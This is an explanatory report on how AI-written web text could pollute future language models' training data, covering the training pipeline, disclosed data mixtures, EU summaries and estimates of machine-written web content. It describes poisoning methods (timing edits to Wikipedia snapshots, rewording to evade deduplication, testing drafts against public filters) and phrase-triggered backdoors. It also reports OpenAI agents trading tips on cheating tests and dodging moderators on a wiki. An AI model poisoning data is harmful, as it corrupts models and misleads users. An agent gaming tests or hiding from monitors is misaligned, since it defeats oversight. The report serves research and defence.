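# Does training AI models on less open-web text limit the threat from a polluted web?

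## How text written by AI agents could reach a future model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of what they know by learning to predict text, and developers have traditionally taken most of that text from the public web. People used to write nearly all of it, but software now writes some of it too. Some of this text comes from autonomous agents, which are AI systems that act and publish over long periods without a person approving each step. When a developer collects web pages to train its next model, it can collect the agents' text too. Machine-written web text is called pollution if it makes a model trained on it worse or less safe, whether or not anyone intended that.

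AI agents already post text on public websites. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they swapped tips for cheating on tests the company had set them. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to independent researchers cited in Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, as Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. Neither article establishes whether the posts ended up in a training set.

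### From a web page to a pretraining corpus

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. An agent's writing might end up in that corpus if, for example, the agent leaves a page of programming advice on a small public wiki.

A page can enter a web crawl only if it is online when the crawler visits. A web crawl is text that a program collects automatically from public pages, and the largest public archive of such text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new crawl about once a month. Its September 2026 crawl holds 2.17 billion pages. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell crawlers what not to collect, and it favours sites close to the well-linked core of the web, so it may not visit an obscure wiki for a long time. Moderators may delete the page before the crawler visits,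 as those of the German wiki began to do in June. Deleting the page later doesn't remove the crawler's stored copy, because nobody alters the archive files after writing them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the same weakness in Wikipedia, which releases snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker edits an article just before a snapshot, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if volunteers revert it minutes later.

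The next step is text extraction. The stored page mixes text with code, menus and layout, and an extraction program is designed to keep only the passages a reader would want. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, so the stored page lacks anything that a script adds later in the reader's browser.

What happens next depends on the developer. The fullest public account is for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its data and code along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They used simple rules to remove known spam sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. The wiki page would probably pass these rules if the agent wrote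 a few clean paragraphs of English.

Deduplication then cut the pool to 9.7 billion by removing exact copies, near-copies and long passages that recurred across documents. An agent therefore gains little by pasting one message onto a thousand pages, but it can avoid removal by rewording the message each time, which takes a language model almost no compute. The team kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-copies, so if an agent republishes a human-written article with a few sentences changed, the agent's version may replace the original.

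The team next filtered for quality, using a small classifier to score every document by how closely it resembled examples of good text. Several of the collections that supplied those examples consist largely of chatbot conversations, so fluent, helpful-sounding machine prose has no obvious disadvantage. The team then sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and decided how often to sample from each. In one illustration, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. So the wiki page might be discarded, or the model might train on it several times. The final mixture drew on 3.15 billion web documents, a little over 1% of the number at the start.

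Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, condense this route into a product of three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

The inclusion probability is the chance that text aimed at a web page ends up in the final training set. It is the product of three factors: the chance that an outsider can place text on the page, for instance through an open comment form, the chance that the text survives crawling and extraction, and the chance that it passes the developer's filters. If the inclusion probability is p, someone who wants n documents in the corpus must try about n/p pages. With a chance of one in a thousand, 100 documents would take roughly 100,000 attempts, which is a lot for a person typing by hand but not for a program.

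Web text also takes time to reach a model. The Olmo 3 crawls stop at the end of December 2024, about a year before the team described the model. At that pace, pages that agents wrote in mid-2026 would first appear in the training data of models released in 2027.

### What the later training stages add

Mid-training continues the next-token prediction of pretraining on a narrower, higher-quality mixture of text. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, roughly three quarters of an English word.) Olmo 3's mid-training mixture contained 100 billion tokens, against 5.9 trillion in pretraining. About a quarter of it was selected web pages, and more than half was synthetic data, meaning training text that a model generates. A single page carries more weight in this smaller mixture because its share is about sixty times as large as it would be in pretraining. Synthetic data can also be based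 on web text. One part of the Olmo 3 mixture consists of questions and answers that a model produced from Reddit posts.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Contractors and other models write many of these examples. A crawled page can't enter the data directly unless someone turns it into an example, but bad data can also get in indirectly. vgel.me's *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, an early blog post on the subject, points out that volunteers edit fine-tuning sets and share them with little record of where the contents came from. A popular model that had absorbed bad data could spread the fault to every dataset it helps to write.

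In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a reward determines how training updates it. On a mathematics problem, for example, the model writes its own solution and a program checks the answer, so there is no web page to imitate. Web text can still enter through the wording of the tasks or, if the model has a search tool, through the pages it opens. Reinforcement learning used to adjust a chatbot's manners more than its abilities. In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), head of pretraining at the company Arcee AI, argues that this changed with the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. Singh also thinks the names of the training stages are losing their meaning, because some developers now put conversational examples into pretraining, and he prefers to distinguish only between next-token learning and reinforcement learning. That division suits the study of pollution because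 next-token learning pushes a model to imitate whatever text is in the mixture, whenever it appears in training.

### Undirected pollution and poisoning

Most agents that publish on the web are not trying to influence a future model. Their text is undirected pollution, a by-product of other work. The agents on the German wiki wrote for one another. When moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page to keep a channel open, but it was not trying to shape training data. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post, comment and vote, produces the same kind of material in bulk. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from its first 12 days. They caution against calling this activity autonomous because it peaks in American and European business hours, which suggests that people often set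 the agents going.

Poisoning is pollution that a person or an agent places deliberately to change a future model. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Since then, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* has described people who seed misleading text as a protest against AI companies. State propaganda is harder to classify. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's disinformation research group DFRLab, found material from the pro-Russian Pravda network in Common Crawl, but this does not show whether the publishers were writing for models or for human readers.

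Whether someone writes text to poison a model matters in practice because a poisoner can adapt to filters. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker with no inside knowledge of any developer, only an ordinary web user's access and some software for posting comments automatically. That attacker can still download the public filtering tools, test drafts against them and post the versions that pass. Text written without intent to poison isn't tested this way, though there may be far more of it.

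### Four kinds of harm

The mildest harm is a loss of quality and diversity. A model that trains on thousands of near-identical agent posts may write just as repetitively. Errors can also build up. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a loop in which models generate made-up facts, crawlers collect them unchecked, and the next models generate more.

False beliefs are a narrower problem. Suppose many comment sections contain the claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault for rough roads, an example from Graf and colleagues. A model that has learned the claim may repeat it to someone choosing a car, who can't know where it came from.

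Pollution could also change how a model tends to act across many situations. If the training text contains posts in which AI agents advise each other on hiding from human monitors, the next model may learn that hiding is something AI systems do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that the ordinary amount of discussion about AI in training text already affects a model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

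The last harm is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model might answer normally until a question contains some odd phrase, and then produce gibberish or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Testers who do not know the phrase are unlikely to find the backdoor.

### The reassuring argument

Some developers now draw less of their training data from general web text and more from code, synthetic data, licensed sources and reinforcement learning. That suggests an argument for calm:

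1. The web's share of training is falling.
2. The harm from pollution depends on that share.
3. The data that replaces web text is clean.
4. Therefore the threat from a polluted web shrinks.

Reducing the web's share of training data protects a model only if that share falls faster than the polluted share of the web grows. If the web's share of training halves while the polluted share of the web triples, the polluted share of training rises by half. Measurements of how much of the web is machine-written and tests of how much injected text gets past the filters are therefore relevant to the conclusion, although the argument's premises mention neither.

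The evidence that web text makes up a falling share of training data comes from developers' disclosures. To show the decline, Singh compares GPT-3, at roughly 85% web text, with the recent MAI-Thinking-1, at 15%, but he writes about capability and draws no conclusion about safety. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train models on known amounts of bad text, can test whether harm falls with that share. Judging how clean the replacement data is requires studies of synthetic and licensed data, and of what models encounter during reinforcement learning.

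The vgel.me post comes closest to defending the argument as a policy. It suggests that new datasets, either written by people or generated by models and verified by people, "may be our best bet". The post also warns about a popular poisoned model, which is a reason to avoid generated data that people haven't verified. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) raises the further concern that a model's undesirable values can pass to another model through generated text that looks entirely neutral, in which case reading the data for harmful content would not reveal the problem.

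Other researchers are calm for reasons that have little to do with the data mixture. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the spread of AI-generated content does not necessarily make models deteriorate, with human-made material still central to what they learn. It also acknowledges that the real path from one model's output to another's training data is considerably more complex than its framework. The argument concerns model quality, and an excellent model could still contain a backdoor. Brach and colleagues would treat a crawl of an agent platform as about as risky, on average, as any other unfiltered social media. They would still screen it for leaked passwords and for the many links back to the platform, which could draw in future crawlers.

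### Poison count and poison share

Much of the disagreement is about how to measure a model's exposure to polluted text. The poison count is the number of polluted documents a model sees in training, and the poison share is the fraction of its training tokens that come from those documents. If the count is n, the polluted documents average L tokens each, and the training run covers T tokens, then the share is nL/T.

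A hypothetical developer has one trillion tokens of training data, all from the web, including 1,000 polluted documents of 1,000 tokens each. Polluted text makes up one millionth of the data. If the developer keeps all the web text and adds three trillion tokens of code and synthetic text, the web's share falls from 100% to 25% and the polluted share falls to a quarter of what it was, but the model still trains on all 1,000 polluted documents. If the developer instead keeps the total at one trillion tokens and replaces a random three quarters of the web text with code, the web's share is also 25%, but only about 250 polluted documents remain. A published figure for the web's share would be the same in both cases.

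If harm depends on the share of poisoned documents, both developers have cut it by three quarters, but if it depends on the number, the developer who only added data has gained nothing. There is some evidence that the number matters for backdoors. Researchers quoted in Futurism's *Eat This, Trust Me* concluded that a backdoor's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues cite the same work for a figure of 250 documents, the number the more cautious developer in the example still has.

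The other harms may not behave like backdoors. A general decline in quality plausibly depends on the polluted share of all training text, since it reflects the average of everything the model trains on. False beliefs may depend instead on how much of the text about a particular question is polluted. A few hundred documents are a tiny fraction of the millions about a famous company, but they could be most of what the web holds about an obscure one. Graf and colleagues raise a similar worry about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily saturate the available text.

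## What developers disclose about their training data

The first premise of the reassuring argument is that the web's share of training data is falling. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial training set, so support for this premise depends on what developers choose or have to publish. Few publish a data mixture, the proportions in which they sample web text, code, books and other sources during training. The case for a decline relies heavily on two published mixtures, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from Microsoft in 2026.

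### From GPT-3 to MAI-Base-1

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from five sources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that filtered pages from Common Crawl made up 60% of the mixture and WebText2, a dataset OpenAI collected by scraping links, made up 22%. Two collections of books supplied 8% each and English Wikipedia 3% (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). Web scrapes accounted for 82% of the mixture, or 85% with Wikipedia. Singh uses the 85% figure, which suits the study of pollution slightly better because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

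GPT-3's developers sampled the sources they trusted out of proportion to their size. Training covered WebText2 about 2.9 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. The model would therefore have trained on any bad edit in the Wikipedia data several times. However, the crawls dated from 2016 to 2019, before language models could write fluent pages in bulk. Although 85% of GPT-3's training data came from the web, very little of it would have been the machine-generated text that now causes concern.

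OpenAI has published no comparable table for its later models, but outsiders have tried to estimate the figures. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) starts from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects what the sample contained. For GPT-3.5, the paper estimates that the sample was 62.6% code, 27.3% web text, 6.8% books and 0.2% academic articles. OpenAI may have trained the model on a different mixture, so these numbers are only a hint. If they are roughly right, the move towards code began years before agents started posting on public wikis, and fear of pollution cannot have been the reason for it.

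A recent and unusually detailed mixture appears in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report for a reasoning model that the company released in June 2026. Its base model, the version that comes out of pretraining and mid-training, is called MAI-Base-1. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as GPT-3:

| Source family | Share of training | Training tokens (trillions) | Unique tokens (trillions) | Average epochs |
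|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| STEM | 15.8% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Math | 5.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 4.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Web text | 14.9% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Multilingual (other) | 1.6% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |
| Total | 100% | 30.0 | 29.2 | 1.03 |

Unique tokens are those that remain after deduplication. An epoch is one full pass through a source, so 0.55 epochs means the model trains on about 55% of the available web text. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, although Microsoft lists mathematics in a separate row. Code makes up more than half of the mixture partly because Microsoft tuned the proportions against a set of tests in which coding counts for half the score.

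### A smaller share of a much larger total

Between the two models the web's share fell from 82% to 14.9%, which is a factor of about 5.5. The total grew by a factor of 100, so the amount of web text went up:

GPT-3: 0.82 × 0.3 trillion ≈ 0.25 trillion tokens

MAI-Base-1: 0.149 × 30 trillion ≈ 4.5 trillion tokens

That is roughly an 18-fold increase. Little of it comes from repetition, because MAI-Base-1 was trained on each available piece of web text less than once on average. Microsoft would have had to cut the web's share below 1% for the model to train on no more web text than GPT-3 did.

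Common Crawl pages supply about 76% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, or roughly 4.5 trillion. MAI-Base-1 trains on about the same amount of general web text, but that text makes up a share of its data about five times smaller than Olmo 3's because Microsoft added some 25 trillion tokens of other material.

Suppose that one web document in a million is polluted, that polluted documents pass the filters as easily as others, and that a document averages 1,000 tokens. GPT-3 would have trained on about 250 polluted documents and MAI-Base-1 on about 4,500, but polluted tokens would have fallen from about 0.82 to 0.15 per million training tokens. MAI-Base-1 would suffer less than a fifth of the harm GPT-3 did if harm is proportional to the share of polluted tokens, but 18 times as much if it is proportional to the number of polluted documents. The example understates MAI-Base-1's exposure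 because it assumes the same pollution rate for both models, and a crawl from 2025 surely contains more machine-written text than one from 2019.

### What the web row leaves out

The 14.9% figure covers only what Microsoft labels web text, so it understates how much of the corpus comes from the web. When a dataset fits several categories, Microsoft counts it under the first matching row of the table. A physics tutorial from a university website goes under STEM and a page of worked algebra under math, so neither counts as web text. According to Microsoft AI, the whole corpus comes from four base sources: ordinary web pages, PDFs from the web, books and journals, and public code on GitHub.

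Web text, PDFs and the remaining multilingual text almost certainly come from the web, and they total 14.9 + 4.7 + 1.6 = 21.2%. The STEM and math rows also total 21.2%. Leaving code aside, the web-derived share is therefore between about 21%, if all the STEM and math material came from books and journals, and about 42%, if it all came from the web. That is 6.4 to 12.7 trillion tokens, or 26 to 52 times the web text in GPT-3's training. The true figure is probably well above the lower limit, because Microsoft treats STEM and math web pages as major sources in their own right when it compares mixtures.

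A low web share also partly reflects how thoroughly a developer has sorted its pages by subject. When near-copies of a document appear in several datasets, Microsoft keeps the copy in the dataset it ranks highest and deletes the others. Changing one dataset can therefore move text from one row to another without adding anything new to the corpus.

The sorting also changes how often the model trains on a page. MAI-Base-1 trains on the average document in the math row 5.28 times, compared with 0.55 times for web text. A polluted math page that passed Microsoft's filters could therefore get nearly ten times the exposure of one in the general web row, which would give someone trying to poison a model a reason to write about mathematics. Microsoft filters math pages more carefully, which may offset some of this advantage.

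Code can be polluted too, even though it has its own row in the table. Anyone can publish a repository on GitHub, including an AI agent with an account, and repositories contain ordinary prose in comments and documentation. Microsoft's pipeline for web pages also has a branch for code, so some pages about programming probably count towards the 54.6%. A developer that replaces general web text with public code is still using a source that strangers can write to. Only the books and journals row, at 3.1%, is by definition made up of works that usually go through a publisher.

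Microsoft's web crawl also includes sites that are easy to post on. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which the company published to comply with EU law, lists forums, blogs and community question-and-answer sites among the crawled content. According to the same summary, many of the domains that supplied the most text belong to social networks, online shopping platforms or services that host people's websites and blogs. A good part of the web text comes from sites where an agent could open an account, although the technical report describes the training data as "clean, enterprise-grade".

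Web text's share of the mixture shrinks again in mid-training. Microsoft trains the model on a further 3.55 trillion tokens, all from the pretraining corpus, and raises STEM and math to 35% of the mixture while keeping code at 55%. Everything else, including general web text, shares the remaining 10%, which is still 355 billion tokens, more than GPT-3's entire training run. Microsoft draws the material it selects to strengthen reasoning mainly from the PDF corpus, which is also web data, though labeled separately.

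### Opposite policies on synthetic data

A developer can also reduce the web's share of its training data by generating text, but policies on this differ sharply. Microsoft AI uses no synthetic data from language models in pretraining or mid-training. It argues that a model acquires abilities faster by imitating another model, but then lacks the steerability and robustness needed for long reinforcement learning runs. Microsoft AI also tries to remove AI-generated pages from the data it collects. It uses language models to process some web pages, but they only select which passages to keep and can't add text.

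The ban on synthetic data applies only through mid-training. In supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Microsoft uses synthetic data generated by its own internal models, including checkpoints (saved versions) of MAI-Base-1. Some fine-tuning prompts come from users' conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, and a model writes the responses. Using internal models keeps out text from other companies' models, but any fault that the base model picked up from the web could influence the examples it writes.

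Other developers, including NVIDIA (Nemotron 3 Ultra), Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and Arcee AI (Trinity Large), put synthetic text into pretraining itself. A common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing documents, often to make them clearer or to turn them into questions and answers. Rephrasing makes the web's share of the training data harder to interpret. If a developer has a model rewrite half of its web pages and counts the results as synthetic data, the web's share halves, even though the rewritten text still derives from web pages. The proportions also don't show whether rewriting removes any pollution, which would have to be tested.

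Two companies that both report a 15% web share could therefore have very different data in the other 85%. Microsoft's is supposed to be writing and code produced by humans, most of it public. A company that rephrases heavily could have a large amount of rephrased web text there, along with whatever the rewriting model added.

### What EU law makes developers publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. They must follow a template from the AI Office, the EU body responsible for these models, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the aim as transparency that helps people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. That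 aim shapes the template, since a novelist, for example, wants to know whether a company used a certain collection of books. Estimating exposure to pollution, however, requires knowing how much of each source went in.

The template asks for the types of source, the names of crawlers and the dates of collection. For the amount of text it offers three ranges, of which the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Three of the resulting documents are Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Microsoft summary:

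| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of summary | 23 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Crawl period | March 2024 to July 2026 | About March 2013 to May 2026 | February 2024 to December 2025 |
| Latest data of any kind | July 2026 | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 |
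| Uses Common Crawl | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic data | Yes, partly from unreleased Anthropic models | Yes, from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and specialised models | Yes, in post-training |
| Proportions of sources | None | None | None |

Even Microsoft leaves the percentages out of its EU summary, so readers need its technical report to learn that code makes up more than half of the pretraining data.

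The summaries confirm that all three companies still use the web as a source, along with many others. Anthropic lists licensed datasets, private datasets from third parties, chats and coding sessions that users allow it to use, and text from physical works that it acquired. OpenAI also pays experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. It generates synthetic data for areas where specialised material is scarce, for uses that include instruction following, coding and safety. Neither company says how much synthetic text it uses or at which stage of training, so it is unclear whether this text replaces web pages in pretraining, as at Arcee AI, or only supplies examples for post-training, as at Microsoft.

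The crawl dates are more informative. The delay between crawl and release may have been much shorter for Claude Opus 5 than the year or so for Olmo 3. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 on the EU market on 23 July 2026 and says its crawl ended that month. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended about three months before release. Anthropic's crawl period overlaps the weeks when OpenAI's agents were posting on the German programming wiki, although there is no evidence that Anthropic's crawler visited the site. Anthropic may also have used the most recent pages only in the later stages of training, or not at all, since it describes its crawler as collecting content that "could potentially contribute" to training.

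The date a crawl began also affects how much chatbot text it contains, because page copies stored before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 contain hardly any. OpenAI's crawl period goes back to 2013, so most of it predates ChatGPT. Anthropic's own crawl began in 2024, so it would have to rely on Common Crawl or another archive for older copies. A developer worried about pollution could give old copies more weight than new ones. The summaries do not break the web text down by year, though that breakdown might indicate exposure better than the web's overall share of the training data.

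### How complete the summaries are

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has been tracking whether companies comply. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, it had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 more models should have had one, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The summaries were hard to find, and they typically received a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary because it has to judge for itself which models the law covers.

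Two of the omissions that the AI Accountability Lab describes make pollution harder to trace. Most providers say that they use Common Crawl but don't specify which crawls. If they did, a researcher could download the same files and check whether they included pages from, for example, the German wiki or Moltbook. The template also asks for the domains that a company crawled, but no provider had named specific websites. An outsider who finds a polluted page therefore can't use the summaries to learn whether a particular model could have trained on it. Copyright disputes give companies a strong reason to stay vague. Microsoft AI, which discloses more than most, still withholds the full list of its datasets and suppliers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons".

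Small developers that work in the open, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, get the best grades. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 gets a C, and both get a D+ for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* evaluation faults Anthropic for describing no individual dataset except Common Crawl. The developers whose exposure matters most for future frontier models are therefore among those about which the least is known.

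Summaries can also fall behind the models people use. Google (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, the date at which the training data largely ends. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card gives a cutoff of March 2026, but that model is on the lab's list of missing summaries. Fourteen more months of web text thus entered Google's models without any EU summary that the lab could find. Moltbook launched and agents spread rapidly during those months.

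### System cards and model cards

At release, developers also publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model and its safety tests. These documents have grown long, but their sections on training data have not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says little more than that the company used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic (2026) describes the data for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as a proprietary mix of public information from online sources, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data from other models. It says it cleaned the data using methods including deduplication and classification.

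Google reuses its descriptions of training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a large and diverse collection that includes public web documents, code, images and audio. Google repeats the phrase about a large and diverse collection in the EU summary for Gemini and in the summary for Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the research centre's index of company openness, gives Google zero points for disclosing how it acquires data.

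In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than its predecessor partly because of improvements that start with the composition of the pretraining data. So at least one leading developer now adjusts its pretraining mixture to improve behaviour as well as capability, which fits the idea that ordinary text about AI affects how a model acts. The card doesn't describe the changes. OpenAI may have removed certain documents, added synthetic ones or reweighted whole sources, and only some of these changes would lower the share of web text.

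### How far Microsoft's table can be generalised

The leading closed developers disclose the types of sources they use but not the proportions, so the evidence for a falling web share comes from a handful of models. MAI-Base-1 may not be typical of the leading closed models. Microsoft excludes synthetic data from pretraining, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not say they do, and it chose its data mixture mainly to improve coding. Microsoft AI compares MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model even when the report came out. GPT-3 and MAI-Base-1 also come from different companies, so the drop in web share from 82% to 15% partly reflects differences between the two developers rather than change over time. Olmo 3, a capable recent model, was still trained on about 76% web text.

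The first premise holds in a modest form. Some developers have greatly reduced the web's share of their training data, though the size of the reduction depends on what counts as web text. They did this to make their models more capable, not to make them safer. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the decline is a plausible guess based on their stated use of code and synthetic data.

It is easier to be confident about the amount of web text than about its share. Anthropic and OpenAI both report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. If only 15% of a 10-trillion-token training set were web text, as in Microsoft's table, that would still be 1.5 trillion tokens, about six times the web text GPT-3 trained on. The amount would have fallen since 2020 only if the web's share were below 2.5%. Neither company has suggested that its share is that low, and both were still running their crawlers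 in 2026.

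## How much of the crawled web is machine-written

How much a model is protected by training on a smaller share of web text also depends on how polluted the web is. No one has measured that directly, because it would require working out which pages harm a model. Several groups have measured how much of the web is machine-written, which puts an upper limit on the polluted share. The polluted share is probably far lower, because pages like a roofing company's chatbot-written list of services do a future model little harm.

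### Estimates from 10% to 50%

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl releases between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran all 490,000 pages through Open Pangram, a free detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship if it scored at least 0.2. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of pages met that threshold.

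Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%. These pages are a small and unusual group, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that software can read, according to Pew Research Center's account of the method. If 35% held for every recent page and older pages contained no AI text, recent pages would make up only 29% of the crawl (10 ÷ 35, where 10% is the overall figure). So either most of the crawl is old or undated recent pages contain less AI text than dated ones, and probably both.

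Studies of new material report similar or higher figures. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 and averaged the results. A year after ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles were mostly AI-generated. The share reached about half in early 2025 and has stayed there since.

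Researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive sampled English-language websites, rather than articles, from the archive's Wayback Machine for each of 33 months up to May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35% of newly published sites were fully or partly AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Counting only fully AI-generated sites roughly halves the figure to 17.6%, according to *Dead Internet Theory Is 17% of the Way to Becoming Reality*, a news report on the same study.

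*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) also classifies whole sites, and counts a site only if most of its prose is machine-written. Of the sites that first appeared in its Common Crawl sample in early 2026, 20.9% met that standard, compared with 2.0% of those that first appeared in late 2022.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey, covering 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl releases. After correcting for detector errors, it estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

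| Study | What it counted | Latest period | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% (English only: 32.8%) |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI | January to March 2026 | 49.9% |
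| Internet Archive study | New English sites, any AI | May 2025 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | Newly archived English sites, mostly AI | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread between estimates arises because some count the pages published in a given month and others count all the pages online that month. A crawl collects old pages along with new ones, so its machine-written share lags behind the share among new pages. This also explains why Graphite reports a plateau while Visokay and colleagues report that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since. If half of all new articles are machine-written, the machine-written share of the whole web keeps rising as new pages accumulate and old ones disappear. Articles are also especially likely to be machine-written, since companies publish them in bulk to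 attract search traffic.

The gap between 10% and 32.8% for English pages is more puzzling, because both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl data collected within a month of each other. One reason is that Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes about 42% of what Common Crawl captures. They also adjusted for AI text the detector misses; in tests, it caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text. If none of the short pages counted as AI-written, undoing both steps would bring 32.8% down to about 14% (32.8 × 0.58 × 0.73). The remaining difference could come from the cut-off score or from menus and footers left in the plain-text files Pew used. The higher estimate is more relevant to training data, since developers usually discard very short pages too.

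The two studies agree better on where AI text is common:

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Universities and government bodies still publish mostly human text, but a developer can't rely on them for large amounts of it. The Pew sample for 2026 contains 18 times as many .com pages as .edu and .gov pages combined.

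The amount of machine-written text a developer collects also depends on when it crawled the web. At the growth rates Visokay and colleagues report, the machine-written share was about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025. If pages were drawn evenly across each company's crawl period, about 14% would be machine-written for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, crawled from March 2024 to July 2026, and roughly 3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose longer crawl period began in 2013. The real figures depend on how each company weights pages by date.

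On a rough estimate, the cut in the web's share of training data has been too small to offset the growth of machine-written text by itself. The web's share fell by a factor of about 5.5 between GPT-3 and MAI-Base-1, while the machine-written share of the web rose by a factor of about 12 between February 2023 and August 2026 alone. A developer that used Microsoft's mixture with an unfiltered crawl from August 2026 would get about 3.6% of its training data from machine-written web text (14.9% × 24%), assuming machine-written pages are about the same length as others. For GPT-3, whose crawls ended in 2019, the figure was close to zero. Microsoft tries to remove AI-generated pages, so its own figure should be lower than 3.6%.

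### What detectors can and cannot show

Detectors look for statistical traces of a language model's style. Open Pangram learned them from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, the detector that He and Govindan used, instead measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, on the assumption that machine text is more predictable. This method can misclassify human text that the models have memorized. He and Govindan's system classified htmlbible.com as machine-written because the site hosts the Bible.

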